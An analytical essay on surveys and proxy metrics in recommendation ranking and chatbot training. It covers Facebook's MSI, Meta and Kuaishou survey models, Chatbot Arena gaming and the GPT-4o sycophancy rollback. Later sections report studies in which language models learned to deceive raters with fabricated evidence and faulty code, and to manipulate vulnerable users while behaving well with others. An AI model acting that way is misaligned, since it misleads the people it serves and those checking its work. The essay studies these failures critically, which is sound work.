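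Surveys depend on people giving honest and considered answers, and what holds for one kind of content may not hold for another. In the Twitter audit, engagement ranking came out slightly better than chronological order across all tweets, but worse for political tweets. Similarly, in a leaked Facebook analysis from 2020, users rated more posts than usual "bad for the world" and fewer "good for the world" among the top 1% or 2% by reach.

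Some platforms already rely less on engagement when ranking certain topics. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed, and two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health content differently from other content.

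## Are survey answers over-optimised once they steer the ranking?

Survey answers can be over-optimised like any other metric, because a ranker almost always uses a model's predictions of the answers, which are a new proxy. In the feed tests that companies have published, ranking partly by these predictions improved people's real answers and usually a few other outcomes. But most of these tests lasted a week or two, and none reports live results for a range of weights on the predicted answers. Chatbot developers have optimised much harder for users' judgements, and sometimes the judgements improved while the chatbots' responses did not.

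### From a few answers to a score for every item

Platforms need a model to predict survey answers because real answers are so scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of video views, and that people respond less than 2% of the time. That is at most about one answer for every 10,000 views, so someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer at most about once every 100 days.

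*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at Meta, describes how to turn such answers into a ranking signal for a video feed. The team's model learns from people who picked one of the two positive or two negative options on a five-point scale. The team dropped the neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. The inputs are data the platform already has for every user and video: the main ranker's predictions of likes and other actions, details of the video, the user's past behaviour, and signs of dislike. The model converts a weighted sum of these inputs into a probability, p, that the user would answer positively about the video.

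The ranker then adjusts its usual score:

final score = base score + boost − demotion

A video with p above 0.76 gets a fixed boost, α. A video with p below 0.38 is demoted by β × (0.38 − p). Videos in between keep their base score. The team chose the thresholds so that about 80% of boosted videos would deserve the boost and about 60% of demoted videos would deserve the demotion. So, leaving neutral answers aside, about 40% of the demoted videos would have got a positive answer.

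Suppose the local news app uses this method with α = 0.02 and β = 0.5, and its value function gives likes a weight of 5, which left the clickbait headline ahead. In the survey, readers say whether they were glad they opened the story.

| Headline | Base score | p | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.020 | 0.320 |
| Clickbait | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.065 | 0.285 |

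The survey model puts the plain headline first. But suppose the clickbait's publisher adds a photo gallery, and galleries usually appear in stories readers are glad they opened. Then p for the clickbait might rise to 0.40, so it is no longer demoted and ranks first again with 0.35, although readers are no happier. Random sampling makes the survey answers hard to game, but it doesn't protect the predictions, because publishers can change the model's inputs.

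The predictions can also be quite inaccurate. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, though higher correlations were possible in some cases. If predicted and actual answers together follow a normal distribution, the post with the highest prediction out of 1,000 will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean prediction, but only 0.65 standard deviations above the mean actual answer. The correlation is low partly because a person's single answer is itself noisy. If half of the variation in answers comes from passing mood, the predictions' correlation with the person's stable opinion would be about 0.28, which is still low.

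Several platforms at the workshop also found that one model worked better for some content or users than for others, and gave cats and politics as an example. A platform that gives the model's predictions the same weight everywhere will therefore trust them too much on some topics, unless it collects more survey answers on those topics.

Kuaishou uses the answers to change the main ranking model instead of adjusting its score afterwards. In Li and colleagues' design, a small set of extra parameters learns only from the survey, so that the far more plentiful clicks don't outweigh the answers. The system also trains the main model to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying, and updates it as new answers arrive. Fresh answers should help for the same reason fresh labels helped in the language-model experiments.

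Kuaishou's survey question, however, appears only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so people who quit a misleading clip after three seconds are rarely asked about it. Bakhshi and colleagues instead showed their question at random, regardless of whether people watched, engaged or skipped.

### Higher ratings on Reels

A ranker that optimises predicted survey answers can fail in two ways. People may like its choices less than the model predicted, or they may answer as favourably as predicted and still be no better off. New answers to the same question can reveal only the first failure.

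In January 2026, Meta described a model trained on an interest survey for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Each day, Facebook asks people in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" A lightweight layer on the main ranking model predicts the answers, mostly from predictions the main model already makes. Videos with high predicted interest get what Meta calls a modest boost, and those with low predicted interest move down.

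The old method used a set of rules to guess people's interests. Its precision was 48.3%, meaning that fewer than half of the videos it labelled good matches were good matches according to the survey. The new model raised precision to 63.2%, recall (the share of real matches found) from 45.4% to 66.1%, and accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were real matches, which makes it possible to reconstruct the results for 1,000 videos.

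| Per 1,000 surveyed videos | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled a match | 369 | 411 |
| Labelled a match, and people agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The old rules were a weak baseline. About 61% of the videos were not matches, so a rule that labelled every video a mismatch would have been 61% accurate, slightly better than the old rules. The survey model is clearly better than both, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are mismatches.

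Meta then ran live tests with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and integrity violations (content that breaks the platform's rules) fell by 0.34%. Meta also says retention improved, but gives no figure for it and no confidence intervals for the other results.

The first two results are partly circular, because Meta measured success with the same survey that the model had learned to predict. They still have some value because the ratings were real answers, not predictions, and could have stayed flat or fallen if the model had been finding videos that merely looked like good matches. But they can't show whether matching people's interests is good for them. Someone with an eating disorder might truthfully say that a diet video matches their interests "a great deal". The drop in violations is more independent evidence,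 but it is small.

Other platforms report a similar pattern. In a seven-day test in two parts of Kuaishou's app, satisfied survey answers rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent, and a seven-day retention measure by about 0.04%. *USM* (2024) describes another platform's survey model, which aims to limit bad experiences. It reports that after launch, the share of survey answers calling content inappropriate fell by 2.06%, user reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

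Li and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of sustained value to users, but a week's data can't support that. Asking people about one video also can't show whether they watched too many. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the more moreish feed led people to watch 14 items when they wanted 10. Those people might still call each video satisfying, so the satisfaction rate and watch time would both look good even though people wished they had stopped earlier.

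### Asking people whether they will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues looked for a survey question that would predict retention better than the usual ones. They asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, and called the answer "retentive relevance". Between December 2024 and January 2025 they collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They also collected 58,872 answers to the interest question and 76,263 to "Was this video worth your time?". They asked each question in a separate survey.

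They then trained models to predict whether each person would come back and watch videos the next day. A model without survey answers was right 78.0% of the time, using people's history from the past 28 days, their activity that day and their reactions to the video. Adding the answer about returning raised accuracy to 83.0%. Adding the answer about interest (78.2%) or "worth your time" (78.0%) made no significant difference. Among people with little history on the platform, the answer about returning raised accuracy from 73% to 76%.

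Five points is a lot for one answer about one video. Habit may be one reason, because people who open the app every morning can truthfully say they'll be back whatever they thought of the video. The models include past activity, which should remove much of this effect, but perhaps not all. The prediction also doesn't show that the video caused anyone to return, which is the effect that matters for ranking.

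The live test gives more direct evidence about causation. For 14 days, Meta boosted and demoted videos based on how it predicted users would answer the question about returning.

| Outcome | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% (± 0.026) |
| Like rate | +0.169% (± 0.100) |
| Skip rate | −0.188% (± 0.085) |
| Reported content | −1.36% (± 0.11) |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% (± 1.3) |

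The gain in sessions is only just distinguishable from zero. Someone who opens the app ten times a week would have about one extra session every six years, though a billion such users would together have about 3 million extra sessions a week. The fall in reports is much larger and more certain. These outcomes don't include the survey itself, so this test avoids the circularity of the Reels ratings.

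There are two reasons to discount these results somewhat. Bakhshi and colleagues list only the statistically significant changes, so readers can't tell how many other metrics they examined. The survey model's inputs also included signs of negative feedback. A model that learns to demote videos likely to attract complaints will reduce complaints, and could do much the same without a survey. Comparing the survey model with a ranker that used only those inputs would show how much the survey answers added.

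Creators can also game the question. If a creator cuts a three-minute recipe in half and ends with "part two tomorrow", viewers will honestly answer that they are very likely to return, even though splitting the recipe only wasted their time. As a target outcome, intending to return is closer to retention than to welfare. In their October 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues said the question captured people's longer-term intentions. In the published version, they say more cautiously that the results don't by themselves establish longer-run effects on user value.

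Meta's and Kuaishou's researchers used nearly opposite evidence to defend their survey questions. Li and colleagues argue that their question is valid because people who reported being satisfied also watched and liked the video more than usual. Bakhshi and colleagues argue that their survey adds something because its answers share little information with engagement. Neither argument is enough on its own, since answers that agreed perfectly with behaviour would make the survey unnecessary, and random answers would also share no information with engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues do have further evidence, because their survey's answers improved the prediction of who came back.

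### Why the interest question might work in one test and not the other

The interest question didn't help predict next-day return in Bakhshi and colleagues' study, yet the Reels team reports that ranking by the same question improved retention. Both can be true, because one answer about one video is a much weaker signal than a change to everything a person sees.

Suppose a well-matched video raises the chance of returning tomorrow by 0.01 percentage points, and about half of all users return. If half of the 58,872 people who answered had seen a good match, the comparison would have a standard error of about 0.41 points, which is too large to detect the effect. Now suppose a new ranker shows everyone ten more well-matched videos a day, raising the chance of returning by 0.10 points. In a test with 5 million people in each group, the standard error is 0.03 points, so the effect is fairly easy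 to detect.

The prediction study may also have missed part of the effect. If a good match makes people watch more today, and people who watch more today are more likely to come back tomorrow, then adding match data to a model that already includes today's activity will barely improve its predictions. Today's activity helps predict who will return, but holding it constant makes it harder to tell whether matching works.

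Another explanation is that the survey answers contributed little to the result. The Reels model mostly combines the main ranker's existing predictions in a new way, which might improve retention even if people's answers added no information. Meta could test this by training the same model on an engagement signal instead of survey answers and running the two versions side by side.

The teams may also have measured different things. Bakhshi and colleagues counted people as returning if they watched more than a small minimum of videos the next day, whereas the Reels account doesn't define its retention metric. It also gives no figure for the gain, which could have been very small. At the 2024 workshop, several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but others did not, depending on the wording and on how they defined retention. Cunningham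 and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on whether using surveys in ranking helps retention. The two accounts from Meta add some evidence, but only over short periods or without numbers.

YouTube has relied on surveys for longer. It asks people to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". This fixes one fault of plain watch time, because a rambling repair video that annoys people no longer earns credit for its length. Cristos Goodrow wrote in 2021 that YouTube had trained a model on the survey responses it received to predict responses for everyone. The stars are therefore predictions for nearly all viewing, so valued watchtime is also a proxy.

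### Chatbot developers and the public vote

The clearest cases of gamed user judgements come from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model rated 20 points above another wins about 53% of the time.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised second place on the leaderboard. The entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta's announcement noted, not the model people could download. The experimental version's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that others could judge the answers. When they added the downloadable version, it ranked about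 32nd.

The votes for the experimental version were real, so people did prefer its answers at a glance. The mistake was to treat its rank as evidence about a different model, or about qualities that a quick vote doesn't measure.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a more general problem. A few companies could test many private versions on the site and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and random error gave each rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated version would appear about 20 points better than it was, which is ordinary regressional Goodhart.

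Singh and colleagues also trained a model on varying amounts of leaderboard data. As the share of this data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test designed to imitate the public votes rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on a separate knowledge test did not improve. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said any developer could test private versions. They later began adjusting ratings for length and formatting by default, a method called "style control". This removes the reward for bullet points and padding, but flattery and false confidence can still win votes.

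### Models that learned to please their raters

Voters on a leaderboard choose between finished models. When a developer instead trains a model directly on people's approval, the model can learn to win approval in ways nobody intended.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After the model was trained on human approval, its answers convinced more people but were not correct more often. People were 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer on the reading questions, and 18 points more likely on the programming problems. The model had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple checks people had time for.

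*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users were easy to manipulate, such as one who rewarded encouragement to keep taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Extra safety training, or filtering the training data with a second model, sometimes helped but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

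In a random sample of 400 users, only about eight would belong to such a group, so average satisfaction would look fine. These were simulations, but the pressure also exists in real products, as OpenAI found with an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which it withdrew in April 2025.

A later study with real people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Surveys about satisfaction and about returning would therefore both have favoured the flattering version.

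### Confirming the gain with a different question

The useful way to test a gain is to ask an independent sample of users a different question and see if their answers still confirm it. The sample has to be independent so that the model hasn't already learned from those users' answers. The question has to be different because new users may share the weakness that the system exploits, and would probably like the emojis too.

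Few of the published cases meet this standard in full, but several include some outcome other than the one that the developers optimised.

| What developers optimised | Other outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted "worth your time" answers for political posts, Facebook, 2020 | Views of misinformation | Down 12% in 15 days |
| Predicted dislikes, Facebook, 2022 | "Worth your time" answers | Up 3.3% |
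| Predicted interest, Reels | Integrity violations | Down 0.34% |
| Predicted intention to return, Meta | Sessions per user | Up 0.030% in 14 days |
| Votes on a chatbot leaderboard | Separate knowledge test | No gain |
| Raters' approval of answers | Correct answers | No gain |

The two older Facebook results come from leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The one from 2022 is the closest to a full test. Facebook trained a model on taps of the small X that removes a post, and used it in ranking. In surveys afterwards, people called more posts worth their time and were 3.9% more likely to say that posts helped them understand political issues. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. A ranker that had only learned to avoid taps on the X would be unlikely to produce all of these changes.

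Most of the other feed tests checked the gain against logs of sessions and reports. These logs are useful evidence, but they have the weaknesses that made surveys attractive. For example, the flattering chatbot would have passed a check on return visits.

Adding a second survey question needn't take much work. The news app could train its ranker on whether readers were glad they opened a story, and ask other readers whether the story matched its headline. The answers to the second question would be a held-out metric.

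A platform can estimate how large the confirmed gain should be. When Bakhshi and colleagues averaged answers by person and type of content, the question about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time". If that relationship holds when a ranker raises the first measure by 0.1 standard deviations, the second should rise by about 0.06. Detecting that rise would take about 4,000 answers per group, or at least 200,000 survey requests per group at Kuaishou's response rate. If the second measure stays flat, the gain in the first probably comes from something specific to that question. A confirmed gain is weaker evidence when the questions are close in meaning, because the same trick may raise both. For example, people who liked being flattered would probably also have called it worth their time.

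A question asked weeks later about something that happened in people's lives would be harder to over-optimise, but would need a longer experiment. In March 2023, WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, by Jonathan Stray and Gillian Hadfield, announced an experiment that might have provided such a test. They and researchers from several universities had been working with Meta for two years on a change to Facebook's feed. The ranking would respond to volunteers' feedback over several months.

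The collaborators do not appear to have published results. Outsiders can't easily run such an experiment, and *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that platforms rarely make their experimental systems available to academics. A browser extension like the one in the Twitter study can reorder what people see, but it can't retrain the platform's ranker on their answers over months, when over-optimisation would be most likely to appear.

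## When metrics and users disagreed, which was right?

In the best-documented disputes, the people who objected were mostly right that something had gone wrong, although usage figures and broad satisfaction surveys looked fine. After Facebook changed its feed in 2018, more people used it daily, but publishers and political parties told the company that the new ranking rewarded anger. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that users had preferred in tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered them. Facebook's 2020 test of demoting posts that users called "bad for the world" is harder to judge, because the survey and the usage figures measured different things and may both have been accurate.

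Nearly all the evidence comes from leaked documents, anonymous employees and the companies' own statements.

### How Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's *Hard Questions* (December 2017) reviewed research linking passive use of social media to feeling worse. In one experiment, students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends. The next month, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over professionally made content, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

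The company also had a business motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* report based on leaked documents, found that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site.

Facebook's data scientists had little more than a month to work out how to measure "meaningful" interactions. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same leak, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also looked at experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The result was a metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI.

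| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz's list differs slightly on invitations.) Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Roughly speaking, a comment was significant if it had at least five different words, so "You people should be ashamed" would qualify but "Congratulations!" would not.

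The formula gave the same credit for a friendly conversation as for an argument. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of BuzzFeed's own posts, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments were long enough to count and none of the shares had added text, the post would have earned 545,000 points before the adjustment for closeness. Even if everyone involved was a stranger, it would have earned 163,500 after the adjustment.

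A large user study helped set these weights, but it apparently asked about types of interaction, not what people said in them. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told CNN that the leaked note doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. The well-being research had a similar gap. Students who post may feel better than students who only read, but that doesn't mean people feel better when a feed picks the posts that get the most comments. One study Facebook cited even found worse mental health among people who clicked "like" on twice as many posts as average.

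### The dashboard and the broad surveys both looked fine

On most of Facebook's own measures the change succeeded. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day, while time on the platform fell as predicted. An internal note from November 2019 called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018, including revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. (The accounts of time spent seem to conflict, perhaps because one covers the whole platform and the other only the feed.)

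Facebook also surveyed users, comparing people who had the new ranking with a holdout group that did not. According to the leaked documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. It isn't clear whether this was a relative increase or a rise of half a percentage point. Changes in measures of whether the feed was relevant, or showed people who were important to the user, were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people with a six-month holdout group found no difference in general well-being.

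Such surveys miss small effects, but this one, with 100,000 respondents, was fairly sensitive. If it split them evenly, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations. With only 10,000 in the holdout group, that difference would have had to be about 0.03. Surveys can also detect a change in well-being when people's lives change enough. In a randomised experiment, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections said they felt better (Allcott, 2019). The survey is therefore decent evidence that average well-being was about the same among people with and without the new ranking.

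But, as with any holdout group, that comparison doesn't measure how publishers responded, because any angrier posts would have reached both groups. It could even show a small gain in satisfaction while both groups became less satisfied than before. The broad surveys therefore probably missed this harm for much the same reason as the dashboard, and surveying more people wouldn't have helped.

Facebook got an earlier warning in the summer of 2018, when its data scientists repeatedly asked users a narrower question, about their feeds, and many said the quality had fallen. These answers show that some users had noticed a decline while the experiments showed slightly higher satisfaction, but Hagey and Horwitz don't mention a comparison group, so the answers can't establish that the ranking was to blame.

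### What revealed the harm

The clearest evidence came from publishers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". After his email, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is only a correlation, and a controversial story may attract both clicks and angry comments.

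In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed the change to the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The parties were adapting their posts to the ranking, a form of adversarial Goodhart that the holdout comparison couldn't have measured.

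These witnesses had an interest in blaming the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and political parties had good reason to blame Facebook for their own negative campaigning. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before the company existed. An outside analysis from 2019, summarised by Nieman Lab (2021), found divisive topics doing well and the "angry" reaction dominating many pages after the change, but it too had no comparison group. Still, a Polish party, Spanish parties and an American publisher had no obvious reason to coordinate, and Facebook's own researchers found an unusual amount of misinformation and violent content among reshared posts. MSI probably made public content angrier, but it is not known by how much.

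Facebook fixed the metric in stages. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that emoji reactions were given five times the weight of a like in 2017. Facebook later cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it announced a cut to zero. According to a July 2020 document, staff had asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable", so the new weight was partly a public-relations decision.

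Another fix removed "downstream MSI", a term that ranked a post higher if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that removing the term for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook removed it for those posts in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed removing it more widely, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But her memo of the meeting says, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," which meant that a large enough drop in the metric staff suspected of causing the problem would block the fix.

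One reason for a wider removal, according to a leaked Facebook experiment plan, was that the software for recognising political posts missed many of them in countries at high risk of violence, so a fix limited to political posts would not work well there. Under the plan, Facebook would have judged the change by its effects on misinformation and inflammatory posts, and also on MSI and sessions as "core growth metrics". In 2021 Facebook moved away from using predicted comments and shares for political posts, a change that Hagey and Horwitz link to user surveys and to criticism of the company after the attack on the US Capitol that January.

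### Demoting what users called "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and trained a model to predict their answers. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes two tests, drawing on an internal summary that the *New York Times* had seen.

In the first version, the ranker strongly demoted posts with a high predicted chance of being rated "bad for the world". People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. According to the summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, and neither sessions nor time spent fell. Facebook approved this second version.

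Roose and colleagues give no figures for either test, so nobody outside the company can say how much quality it gave up for how many visits. A made-up example shows why demoting more posts is no substitute for strongly demoting the worst ones. Suppose the posts with the highest scores get 5% of all views, and users would call 70% of those views bad for the world. The next group also gets 5% of views, and users would call 50% of those bad.

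| Demotion | Bad views removed, per 100 | Other views removed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the first group by 80% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Cut both groups by 30% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The gentler version removes as many acceptable views but a third fewer bad ones. However, it leaves the highest-scoring posts more visible. Since posts with very high reach tended to get worse ratings, that may be why sessions did not fall.

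How the survey question was chosen affects how to read its results. According to a 2023 note by Cunningham, a former Facebook data scientist, the company chose it because the answers tracked measures of misinformation. In his experience, answers to most other questions follow engagement closely and often contradict objective measures of quality. For example, people frequently rate misinformation as "informative" or worth their time.

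The workshop paper cites the same note, so the two are not independent sources. But an internal document from 2020 fits the claim. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it says the question "is meant to support demotion models" that would reduce unwanted negative experiences.

If the claim is right, the drop in objectionable content came partly from the choice of survey question. Ranking posts by whether users found them informative might have increased that content instead.

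So we can't tell from the sessions figure and the survey which version was better for users. The survey asked about the effect on everyone, while sessions reflect what brings an individual back, which may include posts they think are bad for the world. The drop in sessions may also have been temporary, like the drop in watch time after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. Roose and colleagues don't say how long the tests ran. Cunningham thinks demoting "sensitive" content, such as hateful or hyper-partisan posts, often reduces retention, so he would expect less of a recovery than with clickbait.

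### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI updates the models behind ChatGPT by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published a week after the release, says this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

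Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while predicted thumbs ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8. If thumbs ratings have a weight of 0.5, the honest answer wins by 1.05 to 1.00, but if their weight rises to 1, it loses by 1.3 to 1.4. The main signal loses influence even though its own scores and weight stay the same. OpenAI also says that changes to memory and the use of fresher data each looked beneficial separately but may have contributed to the problem in combination.

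OpenAI used four kinds of check before launch. Offline tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality. Safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could do. Experienced staff tried the model themselves, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and recorded their ratings, their preferences between answers, and how they used the product.

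The offline tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and wrote afterwards that this was the wrong call.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds detail from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. This was a small case of best-of-n selection by user approval. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to praise people.

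In its post-mortem, OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, its term for flattery and excessive agreement, because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a channel on the company's messaging system specifically to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than the post-mortem suggests.

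OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about ChatGPT's absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The metrics were also made of users' judgements, so this case does not show that users are more reliable than metrics. The testers who objected before launch were employees, and the people who complained afterwards were the most vocal users, not a random sample. The reactions may have differed because people enjoy a compliment less once they learn that the chatbot gives everyone the same one. Screenshots spread that knowledge within a day, whereas someone in an A/B test sees only their own conversations.

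The A/B test was also badly suited to finding rare, serious harm. After releasing a later model, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given period, equivalent to 560,000 people. A test needs about 1.2 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.08%, and someone must check for those signs. In spring 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

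Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine people who were hospitalised and three who died. The withdrawn update was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of a problem that lasted through the spring and summer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also described the version it restored as too sycophantic. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis rather than just being in use when it happened.

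The role of the thumbs data is uncertain too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams identified it as the cause. In its post-mortem, OpenAI gave only an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed. It has not published results from training the same model without the thumbs signal, which would separate that signal's effect from the effects of the other changes.

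### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might not be enough, because people who received flattering answers in the experiments mentioned earlier were also more willing to use the chatbot again. A month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the worst mental and social outcomes, on average, among those who used it most. Distress may cause heavy use rather than result from it, but either way a high return rate is poor evidence that people are doing well.

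In the post-mortem, OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. As of late 2025, there is no record of expert testers stopping a launch on those grounds.

GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating than earlier models and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

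Some users complained again, this time that the safer model was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let people choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". Users' complaints in April had supported the expert testers' doubts, but in the autumn both the complaints and the usage figures favoured a warmer chatbot, so a firm that always sided with its complaining users would have withdrawn the flattering model and then brought some of it back.

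### Who could block a launch

| Case | First recorded warning | What the people who gave it could do |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | Surveys about feed quality, a few months after launch | Propose repairs to senior executives |
| "Bad for the world" | Users' ratings of widely seen posts | Propose a demotion, subject to its effect on sessions |
| GPT-4o update | Expert testers, before launch | Advise against it |

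In all three cases, a person or a survey gave the first warning that quality was suffering, but that warning could not stop a launch by itself. Usage figures had more influence on launches. The "bad for the world" team went back to find a weaker version after sessions dropped, and a possible drop in MSI limited what Stepanov could launch. OpenAI could block a release over certain safety tests, but it used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and it had no launch test for sycophancy.

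Facebook seems to have responded faster to a falling metric than to users' complaints. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more recommended video. Users were complaining about the quality of their feeds by the summer of 2018, but Facebook didn't remove downstream MSI from political and health posts until spring 2020. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second problem was probably harder to diagnose and fix, but staff at least had a clear number to show for India.

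Executives could also overrule the metrics. Zuckerberg accepted a drop in time spent when he launched MSI. After the November 2020 election, he agreed to put more weight on the quality of news publishers, although staff didn't know how that would affect usage. Guy Rosen, who ran the division that cleaned up the platform, said Facebook had always meant this change to be temporary. A company spokesman said Facebook never makes a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent.

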